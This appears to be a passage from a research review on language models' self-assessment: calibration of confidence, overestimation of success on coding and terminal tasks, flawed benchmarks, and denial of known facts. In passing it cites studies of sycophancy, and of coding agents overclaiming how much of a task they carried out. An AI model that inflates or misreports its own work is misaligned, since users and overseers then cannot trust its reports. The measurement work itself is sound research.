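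A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for all six models, in that their ratings carried more of the available information about which answers were right. Changing the scale can also change the gap. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, ratings stayed clustered near the top. To compare scales, they convert a rating c on a scale from l to u into

(c − l) / (u − l)

A rating of 95 means 95% on the usual scale but 87.5% on a scale from 60 to 100. A model that gave 95 on both would look 7.5 points less overconfident on the second.

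Different forms of question may not measure the same thing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, questioned five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two points and a pass scored zero.

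Under these rules, a model with probability p of being right gains from answering if

p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

The correlations between the three forms ranged from −.07 to .25, far below the minimum of .60 that Ghosh and colleagues had set in advance. They were low partly because the ratings varied little, with 87% of the numerical ratings at 90 or higher, but the passes are harder to dismiss. Larger models may be more consistent, since Barkan and colleagues found that their models' decisions about whether to accept paid tasks were roughly rational given the probabilities the models stated.

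*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that chat models report higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. In after-the-fact studies, researchers should therefore present every answer the same way.

### Effort, ability and skill

Confidence may not be the most useful thing to ask about. In *Beyond Confidence*, published in May 2026, 12 models attempted 38 tasks in eight domains and then rated each attempt from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals.

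Models' ratings of effort and ability generally predicted correctness better than their confidence ratings did, with high effort predicting failure. Replacing confidence with each model's best rating raised AUROC on standard tasks by an average of 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones, and on hard tasks by 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures slightly overstate the practical gain, because a user would have to choose a rating before knowing which one works best. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence more often did best on factual recall, where success has little to do with effort.

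The ratings also helped some models decide which tasks to decline. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of the hard tasks right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline tasks, it was right on 35.2% of those it answered if it first reflected on its confidence, and on 39.4% if it reflected on effort. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash stayed at about 53% whichever rating it reflected on.

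Effort ratings are less suitable for measuring inflation because a model may truthfully report little effort on a question that it gets wrong. *Beyond Confidence* reports that ratings of confidence and ability were almost always too optimistic, while success estimates derived from effort were closer to actual performance and sometimes too low. But a model that rates its effort 3 out of 10 is not claiming that it will succeed 70% of the time, so a gap between the effort-based estimate and actual performance is weak evidence of either inflation or modesty.

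The models in these experiments could see the questions. Rating a skill from a description alone seems to be harder. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues described 31 datasets to four models and asked how well they would predict an outcome in each, such as whether a mushroom is edible or a flight will be late. Each model forecast its own score and rated its confidence in the task twice, once from 1 to 5 and once from 0 to 1.

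For the three weaker models, the self-ratings had little or no relation to performance. The self-ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o tracked its performance somewhat better, but the spread of its predictions was more informative than any of its self-ratings. GPT-4o tended to perform better on datasets where its predictions varied more from case to case, and this spread explained about 60% of the differences in its performance between datasets.

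A general skill rating may fail partly because there is no single skill to rate. Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns of each dataset. For GPT-4o mini, 81% of the variation in performance was within datasets and only 19% was between them. Much of the variation within datasets came from differences in difficulty. After they adjusted for how well a conventional statistical model could do, the share between datasets rose to 53%. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and since the strongest rated itself most accurately, newer models may do so more accurately.

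### Test scores, counts and human ratings

Test scores are the natural criterion when questions have right answers. For conduct, researchers can count acts or collect ratings, and the choice can change the conclusion. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, models' self-rated verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words they wrote, though with 25 models the true correlation could be as high as .47. AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, while human raters gave length only moderate weight. An AI judge's verbosity rating therefore adds little to a word count, and a researcher who wants to know how long-winded a model seems to people needs human ratings.

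Counts are objective, but they rarely share a scale with the self-rating. For example, no word count corresponds to a verbosity rating of 4 out of 5. To compute the gap between the model's self-assessment and its measured behavior, the researcher has to ask the model to predict the count, such as how many words its answer will contain.

Human ratings can use the same scale as the self-rating, although the numbers may not mean the same thing. In an early example, *Comparing the Efficacy of GPT-4 and Chat-GPT in Mental Health Care* (Moëll, 2024), GPT-4 and ChatGPT each replied to 18 questions on subjects such as depression, trauma and communication in relationships. Moëll, a clinical psychologist, scored the replies out of 10 without knowing which model had written them, and the models scored their own replies. GPT-4's replies averaged 9.02 in its own scoring and 8.29 in Moëll's, while ChatGPT's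 averaged 8.94 and 6.52.

Moëll concluded that both models were overconfident, ChatGPT more so. But both models gave most of their replies a 9, which is the fixed-answer problem again, so the difference between the gaps comes almost entirely from Moëll's own scores. The size of each gap also depends on how strict this one rater was. If Moëll had scored the replies one point higher, GPT-4 would have appeared to underrate itself, while ChatGPT would still have overrated itself by about 1.4 points. Moëll also read the two models' replies side by side, which may have made the weaker ones look worse than they would have alone. With several raters, a researcher can at least see how much they disagree, and should put little weight on a gap smaller than that disagreement.

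### When the criterion is wrong

Even a test score can be wrong, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved only if the new code passes hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests checked for three.

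The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If a model fixed all 500 faults correctly but the tests rejected its solutions to those 82, it would score 84%, and an accurate self-rating of 100% would look inflated by 16 points. The real effect could be smaller, because some correct solutions to the flawed problems still pass, or larger, because the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

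The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the true success rate, r the share of correct solutions that the tests reject and a the share of incorrect solutions that they accept. The measured score is

T = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

A model that accurately rates itself at p will then show a false gap of

p − T = pr − (1 − p)a

If 70% of the model's solutions are correct and the tests reject 15% of those, the false gap is 10.5 points. If the tests also accept 10% of the incorrect solutions, the gap falls to 7.5 points.

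Leaked solutions have the opposite effect. SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or of the original programmers' solutions. Given a short snippet of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems but scores 70% with the help of leaked answers. An accurate self-rating of 60% will then look ten points too low, while an inflated self-rating of 70% will look accurate.

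The final score alone doesn't show how much these errors cancel out. Epoch AI, which previously estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Barkan and colleagues used it for their long tasks, so some of the overconfidence they found on those tasks may come from flaws in the tests.

Moving to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. Such tests make an accurate self-rating look too low.

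How much a faulty test matters also depends on what the researcher asks the model. If the question is whether a solution will pass the hidden tests, the test result is the right criterion, although no model could be expected to guess an arbitrary function name that the tests require. If the question is whether the solution is correct, the tests only substitute for expert judgement, and engineers should inspect at least a sample of the passes and failures.

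### Broad traits and specific actions

When a model rates its own conduct, a sound measurement may still concern something other than what the model rated. For example, a researcher might ask a model how cautious it is and then watch it play one card game. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about .20 with specific behaviour, whereas intentions about a specific action correlate with that action at around .47.

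Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They gave 11 models a questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. They also asked about attitudes and intentions towards a specific action, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. The models then completed four tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy under social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

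Each model ran under about 54 combinations of settings, which varied its instructions and the randomness of its output. The correlations show whether a model displayed more of a behaviour under the settings where it reported more of it. The correlations for the specific questions were as follows:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
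| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with correlations of about .07 at best in either arrangement.

The sycophancy result suggests that the questions changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The models' self-reports were fairly consistent between the two arrangements, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of acting tend to adopt it. Some of the advantage that specific questions have over Big Five questions within a conversation may therefore come from suggestion, since Big Five questions contain no hint about how to play a card game.

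The honesty result is better evidence that specific self-reports are informative, since most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. But when Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Models showed more implicit bias in settings where they stated a stronger intention to avoid it.

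A gap between a trait score and a single act is poor evidence that a model inflated its self-rating. If a model describes itself as agreeable and then contradicts a user, it hasn't necessarily overrated its agreeableness. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example. A model may report that it tends to recommend putting the other person's perspective first, yet advise against this when the other person's opinion is harmful. The report can still be true, because a tendency allows exceptions. However, matching the behaviour more closely to the self-report doesn't remove every discrepancy. The scenarios in that study came directly from the questionnaire statements, and self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly.

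To measure this kind of inflation, a researcher should ask the model how often it would do something specific, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and then count how often it does so in separate conversations. A correlation between the predicted and observed rates cannot replace this comparison, because it stays the same when every prediction is off by the same amount in the same direction.

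## Do models overestimate their success at tasks?

Models usually overestimate their success on software tasks. In three studies published between December 2025 and October 2026, every model predicted a higher success rate before starting than it achieved. The results for question-answering are more mixed, and some models estimated their scores accurately or too low.

### Before starting a task

Barkan and colleagues collected advance estimates of success on their 1,140 short Python problems from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

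The models were told to consider each problem very carefully and warned that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences, but they all still overestimated their success rates. More generally capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most models could tell problems they could solve from ones they couldn't somewhat better than chance, though most Claude models did this less well than several GPT and Llama models.

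In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for the same kind of estimate on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a system or repairing a program. They tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion), and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. For each task, they compared the average of five estimates with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts.

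| Model | Success on TBLite (100 tasks) | Gap | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | +13 | 62% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | +22 | 32% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | +38 | 22% | +41 |

The smaller models have larger gaps mainly because they succeed less often. On TBLite, the three models' success rates span 31 points, but their average predictions (about 86%, 77% and 80%) span only nine. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

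Between the two benchmarks, however, Tmax-9B's predictions followed difficulty closely. Its success rate was about 24 points lower on Terminal-Bench than on TBLite, and its average prediction was about 22 points lower. A model that always answers "80%" would have shown no drop in its average prediction. The gap between predicted and actual success stayed almost the same size on the harder benchmark, as it should if the model inflates its predictions by a steady amount. This is the best example of steady inflation among the software studies, although it covers only two benchmarks.

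The evidence of overestimation is weaker for GLM-5.2 than for the other two models, because the prompt did not name the software that would connect the model to the terminal, and performance depends on that software. In a smaller set of runs on TBLite, GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 73% to 84% across four of these programs, so its average prediction of about 86% would be almost right for the best one. The small models' best results were 58% for Tmax-9B and 43% for Qwen3.5-9B, so both would have overestimated their success with any of the four.

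Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks. Their 100 problems came from SWE-bench Pro and required changes to 107 lines of code across four files on average. They tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and at several points asked a separate copy of the same model for an estimate. The copy could read files but not run code, since running the tests might have revealed the answer.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
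|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after finishing, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Before starting, all three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easy and hard tasks.

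Some of this gap may come from faulty tests, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If the tests for those tasks reject every solution, correct or not, and the models solve broken tasks as often as sound ones, their true success rates would be about 50%, 31% and 39%. The estimates after finishing would still be too high by 23, 46 and 22 points. Faulty tests could therefore explain a substantial part of the gap for GPT and Claude, but not all of it.

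### During the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates of its chances to improve after it had read the code and tried a few fixes, since it then has more information than it did at the start. They ran five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. They told the models that they were being tested on their estimates, not on their success at the tasks.

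Most of the models' estimates of their own success did not improve as they worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, which performed worst on the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models, which included o1 and versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated their success no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which widened the gap between those tasks and the ones they went on to fail. Their confidence on the failed tasks then rose too, though more slowly, and the gap shrank. Several of the Sonnet models regained some of the lost discrimination when they reviewed their submitted answers. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better at the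 end than at the beginning.

Kaddour and colleagues instead found that confidence usually fell as models worked through a task. They collected estimates of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Between the first and last estimates, confidence fell on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2 Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was 10 points below its actual success rate.

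This growing doubt was uninformative because it affected successes and failures almost equally. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it solved and by 38 points on tasks it failed, whereas informative doubt would have lowered it more on the failures. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that estimate is imprecise because Gemini solved only 22 of 100 tasks.

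The two studies differ in who made the estimate, which may explain the contrast. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model doing the work also rated its progress. Kaddour and colleagues gave the record of an unfinished attempt to another copy of the model and asked it to check for signs of confusion, among other things. This reviewer may mistake an incomplete attempt for a failing one. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

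Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its success on the same 100 tasks was 64% before starting, 17% near the end and 61% after finishing. Swings this large are hard to explain if the model has one stable opinion of its ability.

### After finishing

Reviews of finished work were poor at separating good code from bad. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Estimates made before the work started scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, even though they used less information. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself. Claude's 95% interval, for example, was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

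Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent could not look up the exact name of a setting that the browser's engine required. After seeing the finished code, the reviewer called the logic sound and put the chance of success at 82%, but the code failed.

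Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. A reviewer that rated everything highly, for whatever reason, would produce the same pattern, so it isn't necessarily a second sign of bias. Favouritism towards a model's own code doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT and Gemini also overrated each other's code.

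Suvarna and colleagues used another test of whether models can tell successes from failures. They had each model score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every TBLite task, then selected the attempt with the highest score. The selected attempt had succeeded 54% of the time with Qwen3.5-9B's scores, 55% with Tmax-9B's and 65% with GLM-5.2's. Random choice would have found a success 42% of the time, and perfect judgement 85%. The models therefore chose better than chance, but far worse than a perfect reviewer would have. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded.

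### Asking for bugs

Because a reviewer that looks for reasons to accept code will usually find some, Kaddour and colleagues tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for problems before estimating the chance of success. This reduced the gap between estimated and actual success from 39 to 26 points for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

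The gap between estimated and actual success rates can shrink without the reviewer getting better at spotting failures. Suppose 30% of solutions work and a reviewer gives each one an 80% chance, so the gap is 50 points. If a new prompt lowers every estimate to 65%, the gap shrinks to 35 points, but working and failing solutions still get the same estimate. If the prompt instead lowers the estimates by 5 points for working solutions and 20 points for failing ones, the average falls by about the same amount. Working solutions then get 75% and failing ones 60%, so a user can tell them apart.

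To find out which of these happened, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates for solutions that worked and for those that failed.

| Model | Drop for working solutions | Drop for failing solutions | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11–12 points | 11–12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
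| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered all the estimates about equally. Statistically correcting the ordinary estimates reduced its calibration error more than the prompt did, to 0.01 compared with 0.30. However, the correction requires a record of past results and can't improve discrimination. Because GPT's ordinary estimates barely separated successes from failures, the corrected ones would mostly lie close to its 35% success rate.

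For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which suggests that the bug-finding reviewers found real bugs. In one failed task, a library website's search results were missing an identifier. The solution added the identifier to a list of fields, and the ordinary reviewer gave it 85%. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the solution 25%. But with 100 tasks, the difference between failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the evidence that looking for bugs helps the models tell them apart is only suggestive.

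### Learning from failure

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become less overconfident when they see their own results. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another, and the model could decline any of them. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one, and then learned the outcome. The researchers told the model to treat each failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

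The contracts were drawn from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. Nine contracts of two kinds can be ordered in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the experiment used each order once, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable. On average, accepting every contract or none would earn nothing, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract.

The estimates for the first contract are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the model had no information about the success rate, which the researchers had set at 50%. The later estimates are better evidence because they followed repeated failures, and every model's average estimate was still above 50% by the ninth contract.

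Some models nevertheless made better decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned considerably more with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions and made almost no profit. More capable models did not always learn more, since Claude Opus 4 performed worse than all the Sonnet models.

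The models that improved did so mostly by declining more contracts, while their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones changed little. A model that ranks tasks even slightly better than chance can profit by rejecting those it rates lowest. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated probabilities, so a researcher who looked only at the probabilities would have missed most of the change in its behaviour.

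### Comparisons with people

None of the software studies included human programmers. Barkan and colleagues note that recruiting them for tasks this long would be expensive. The comparisons with people therefore come from questions and games.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They built the questions by combining facts from an online database according to logical rules, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

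| Respondent | Correct | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 |

Each person answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000. People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but far less overconfident. Four of the five models averaged 94% or 95% confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a coin toss, which suggests that the questions were unusually misleading for that model and that its gap between confidence and accuracy may be larger here than usual.

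People and models were similarly overconfident when they were certain. Answers that people rated at 100% were correct 81% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o. They differed at lower confidence. When people gave an answer a 50% chance, they were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o, a 10-point drop in confidence came with a drop of about 26 points in accuracy, so its answers at 90% confidence were correct just over half the time.

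Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o used only the top of the scale. Its ratings had a standard deviation of about five points, so 90% was low compared with its other ratings. People used more of the scale and rated nearly 35% of their answers at 50%.

In medicine, *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* also found high confidence in wrong answers. Four systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, answered 237 exam questions and rated their confidence. They gave scores of 8 or more to 88% to 94% of their wrong answers and to a slightly larger share of their correct ones.

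*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) asked people and chatbots to estimate their total score on a task before and after doing it, which measures overestimation separately from overprecision.

In their first two studies, which involved predicting real events, estimated and actual scores were close. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly predicted 66% of a set of American football games and estimated that it had got 67% right. People predicted 61% correctly and slightly underestimated their score. On nine Oscar categories, people and ChatGPT-3.5 both overestimated their scores by about 7 percentage points, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average estimate equaled its average score.

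The next three studies used a drawing game similar to Pictionary, difficult trivia questions, and questions about an unnamed university. The table shows the gaps in percentage points before and after each task.

| Respondent | Drawings (20) | Trivia (22) | University questions (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4, then +2 | −2, then −8 | +8, then +4 |
| ChatGPT | +4, then +18 | +15, then +15 | +21, then +22 |
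| Gemini | +46, then +67 | +22, then +30 | +4, then +12 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | −9, then −5 | −1, then +3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | +7, then +2 | +13, then +11 |

ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash tried to recognise the drawings. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the questions. Most strikingly, Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 drawings on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

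Carnegie Mellon University's public summary of this research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task, which is true of the drawing game but not of the trivia questions. On the trivia questions, both Claude models' estimates became more accurate, while people's estimates moved further from their actual score and ended up below what guessing would have earned.

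ChatGPT-4o had a larger average gap than people on both sets of questions, as GPT-4o did in the study by Sun and colleagues. Claude Sonnet's average gap was closer to zero than people's on three of the four estimates in the table. Across these results, models were not consistently more or less overconfident than people.

The size of these gaps is also uncertain, because each model answered the same few questions many times. ChatGPT-4o had a success rate of 63% on 22 trivia questions, which gives its score a standard error of about 10 points however often the test is repeated. Its gap of 15 points could therefore partly reflect an unusually hard set of questions. Comparing models with people is safer, since both answered the same questions.

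Don Moore, who co-wrote *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, has two newer comparisons of people and models under way. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), participants spread their confidence over a range of possible answers, which measures overprecision. In the second study, they guess how people responded to a survey and then estimate their own and others' performance. Researchers could submit forecasts of its result until 30 November 2026 through the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*. Neither listing includes results. The second study should be especially useful because it measures overestimation, overplacement and overprecision on one task.

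### Harder tasks and newer models

The gaps are largest where success is rare, but the relationship varies by model and task. In the terminal study, predictions on the harder benchmark fell almost as much as performance. On LifeEval, the life-expectancy test, Michael and colleagues found that chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% but a 52.8% chance of being right. Reasoning models had almost no gap on average, with 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of being right.

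Reasoning did not bring the same benefit on long software tasks, where Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were at least as overconfident as other models. A life-expectancy question contains all the information a model needs to estimate the odds, whereas a software task may fail because of a detail in a file the agent never opened.

Newer models are not consistently better either. Newer Claude models tended to have smaller gaps, but that result comes from short Python problems. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 overestimated its success by 37 points before starting. GPT-5.2 Codex, which is newer than any GPT model that Barkan and colleagues tested, did so by 35 points.

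GLM-5.2 is the most recent large model with a measured gap, and none of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which tests whether frontier coding agents accurately report how much of a file-review task they carried out, not whether they can predict their success rate.

Stronger models also tend to have smaller gaps on existing benchmarks simply because they solve more of the tasks. According to Suvarna and colleagues, the best systems on Terminal-Bench 2.1 succeed 87.4% of the time, so they can overestimate their success rate by at most 12.6 points. Researchers who want to know whether newer models judge themselves better will need tasks that those models often fail.

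## When do models underestimate what they know or can do?

Models that overestimate their success at software tasks may still deny knowing facts they can correctly identify. The best evidence comes from questions about financial history, where researchers can count both how many answers a model gets right and how many it claims to know.

### Facts that models say they do not know

Analysts often test a forecasting model on past events, which only works if the model hasn't already learned the outcomes. Some check this by asking the model what it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether analysts can trust the answer. They introduced FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover month-end share prices of 50 large companies, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and monthly figures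 such as inflation.

One prompt asked a model to choose the right value from a short list, such as four possible inflation rates for June 2023. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a best guess with the words "I do not know this value", so the model chose a value and a claim about its knowledge together.

A model can get some facts right without remembering them. When measuring accuracy, Qian and colleagues therefore excluded the 47% of numerical facts that a model could have answered correctly by repeating the previous month's value. For interest rates, they averaged the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged months, because a model that always answered "unchanged" would otherwise have scored 78%. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts.

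OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) answered 76% of the factual questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. It got 95% right when it claimed to know the answer and 61% right when it said it did not.

Lucky guesses cannot explain the difference. If GPT-5 had known exactly 38% of the answers and guessed the rest, its expected score would have been

0.38 + 0.62 × 0.27 ≈ 0.55

or 21 points less than it achieved. The 38% refers to all 2,226 facts, including the ones left out of the accuracy score. On the 1,340 facts alone, the published counts imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%. That raises the expected score to about 60%, which is still 16 points too low.

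The same reasoning can run backwards. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is

(score − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27)

The table applies this correction to all six models in the main comparison.

| Model | Correct | Known, after correction | Claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 48% |
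| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 31% |

Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know more than twice as many facts as it probably did, although comparing its claims with its raw score makes the overclaiming seem slight. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts and knew perhaps one in eight.

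### What a denial means

The correction assumes that a model knows a fact completely or not at all. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, yet chose the correct $55.51. A model that roughly remembered Intel trading in the mid-fifties could choose correctly and still be truthful in saying it did not know the price.

The word "know" also implies a threshold of confidence. Suppose a model is 60% sure of every answer, is right 60% of the time, and says "I know" only when it is at least 90% sure. It will never say "I know", although it estimates its own accuracy perfectly. GPT-5's 95% accuracy on the facts it claimed to know is consistent with a strict threshold. No prompt asked for a probability, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5 underestimated its chances of being right or only used the word "know" strictly. For the same reason, the 38 points between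 its accuracy and its claims do not measure a difference on a common scale.

Even so, GPT-5's denials were a poor guide to what it could answer. Qian and colleagues estimated that its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. When tested on facts it denied knowing, it was correct on 75% of those from before that point and 33% of those from after it. A test limited to denied facts would therefore still include many outcomes that the model could identify. Among facts from the same period, GPT-5 was 18 points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing. The difference for the older GPT-4o was 39 points.

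The claims also changed with the instructions. Another version of the prompt included an instruction to assume it was the end of the previous month and predict the value. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%. Denying knowledge is arguably the right way to follow such an instruction, since nobody in May 2023 knew the inflation rate for June.

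### Claims that outlast the knowledge

Models can also keep claiming to know about events that happened after their knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues set the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy was above the midpoint between chance and its 2015 to 2020 level. They set the end of its claims similarly, using half of its earlier claim rate as the threshold.

GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to knowledge ended in the same quarter. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer, Meta, gives its cutoff as December 2023, as does the model when asked. Qian and colleagues conclude that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they believe is their limit, regardless of what they have retained. The Llama result fits this conclusion, though the researchers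 did not test it by changing what a model believes about its cutoff.

With a different threshold, Llama's lag was still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's rose from one quarter to six. GPT-4o's boundaries are therefore much less certain.

Whether models underestimated their knowledge also depended on the type of fact. GPT-5 claimed to know 5% of share prices and got 59% right, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed 2% and got 49% right. GPT-4o claimed none and got 33% right, but guessing among four options would have given it 25%, so it knew few of them. On economic figures, Llama overestimated itself, claiming to know 53% and getting 32% right.

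### Abilities that models deny

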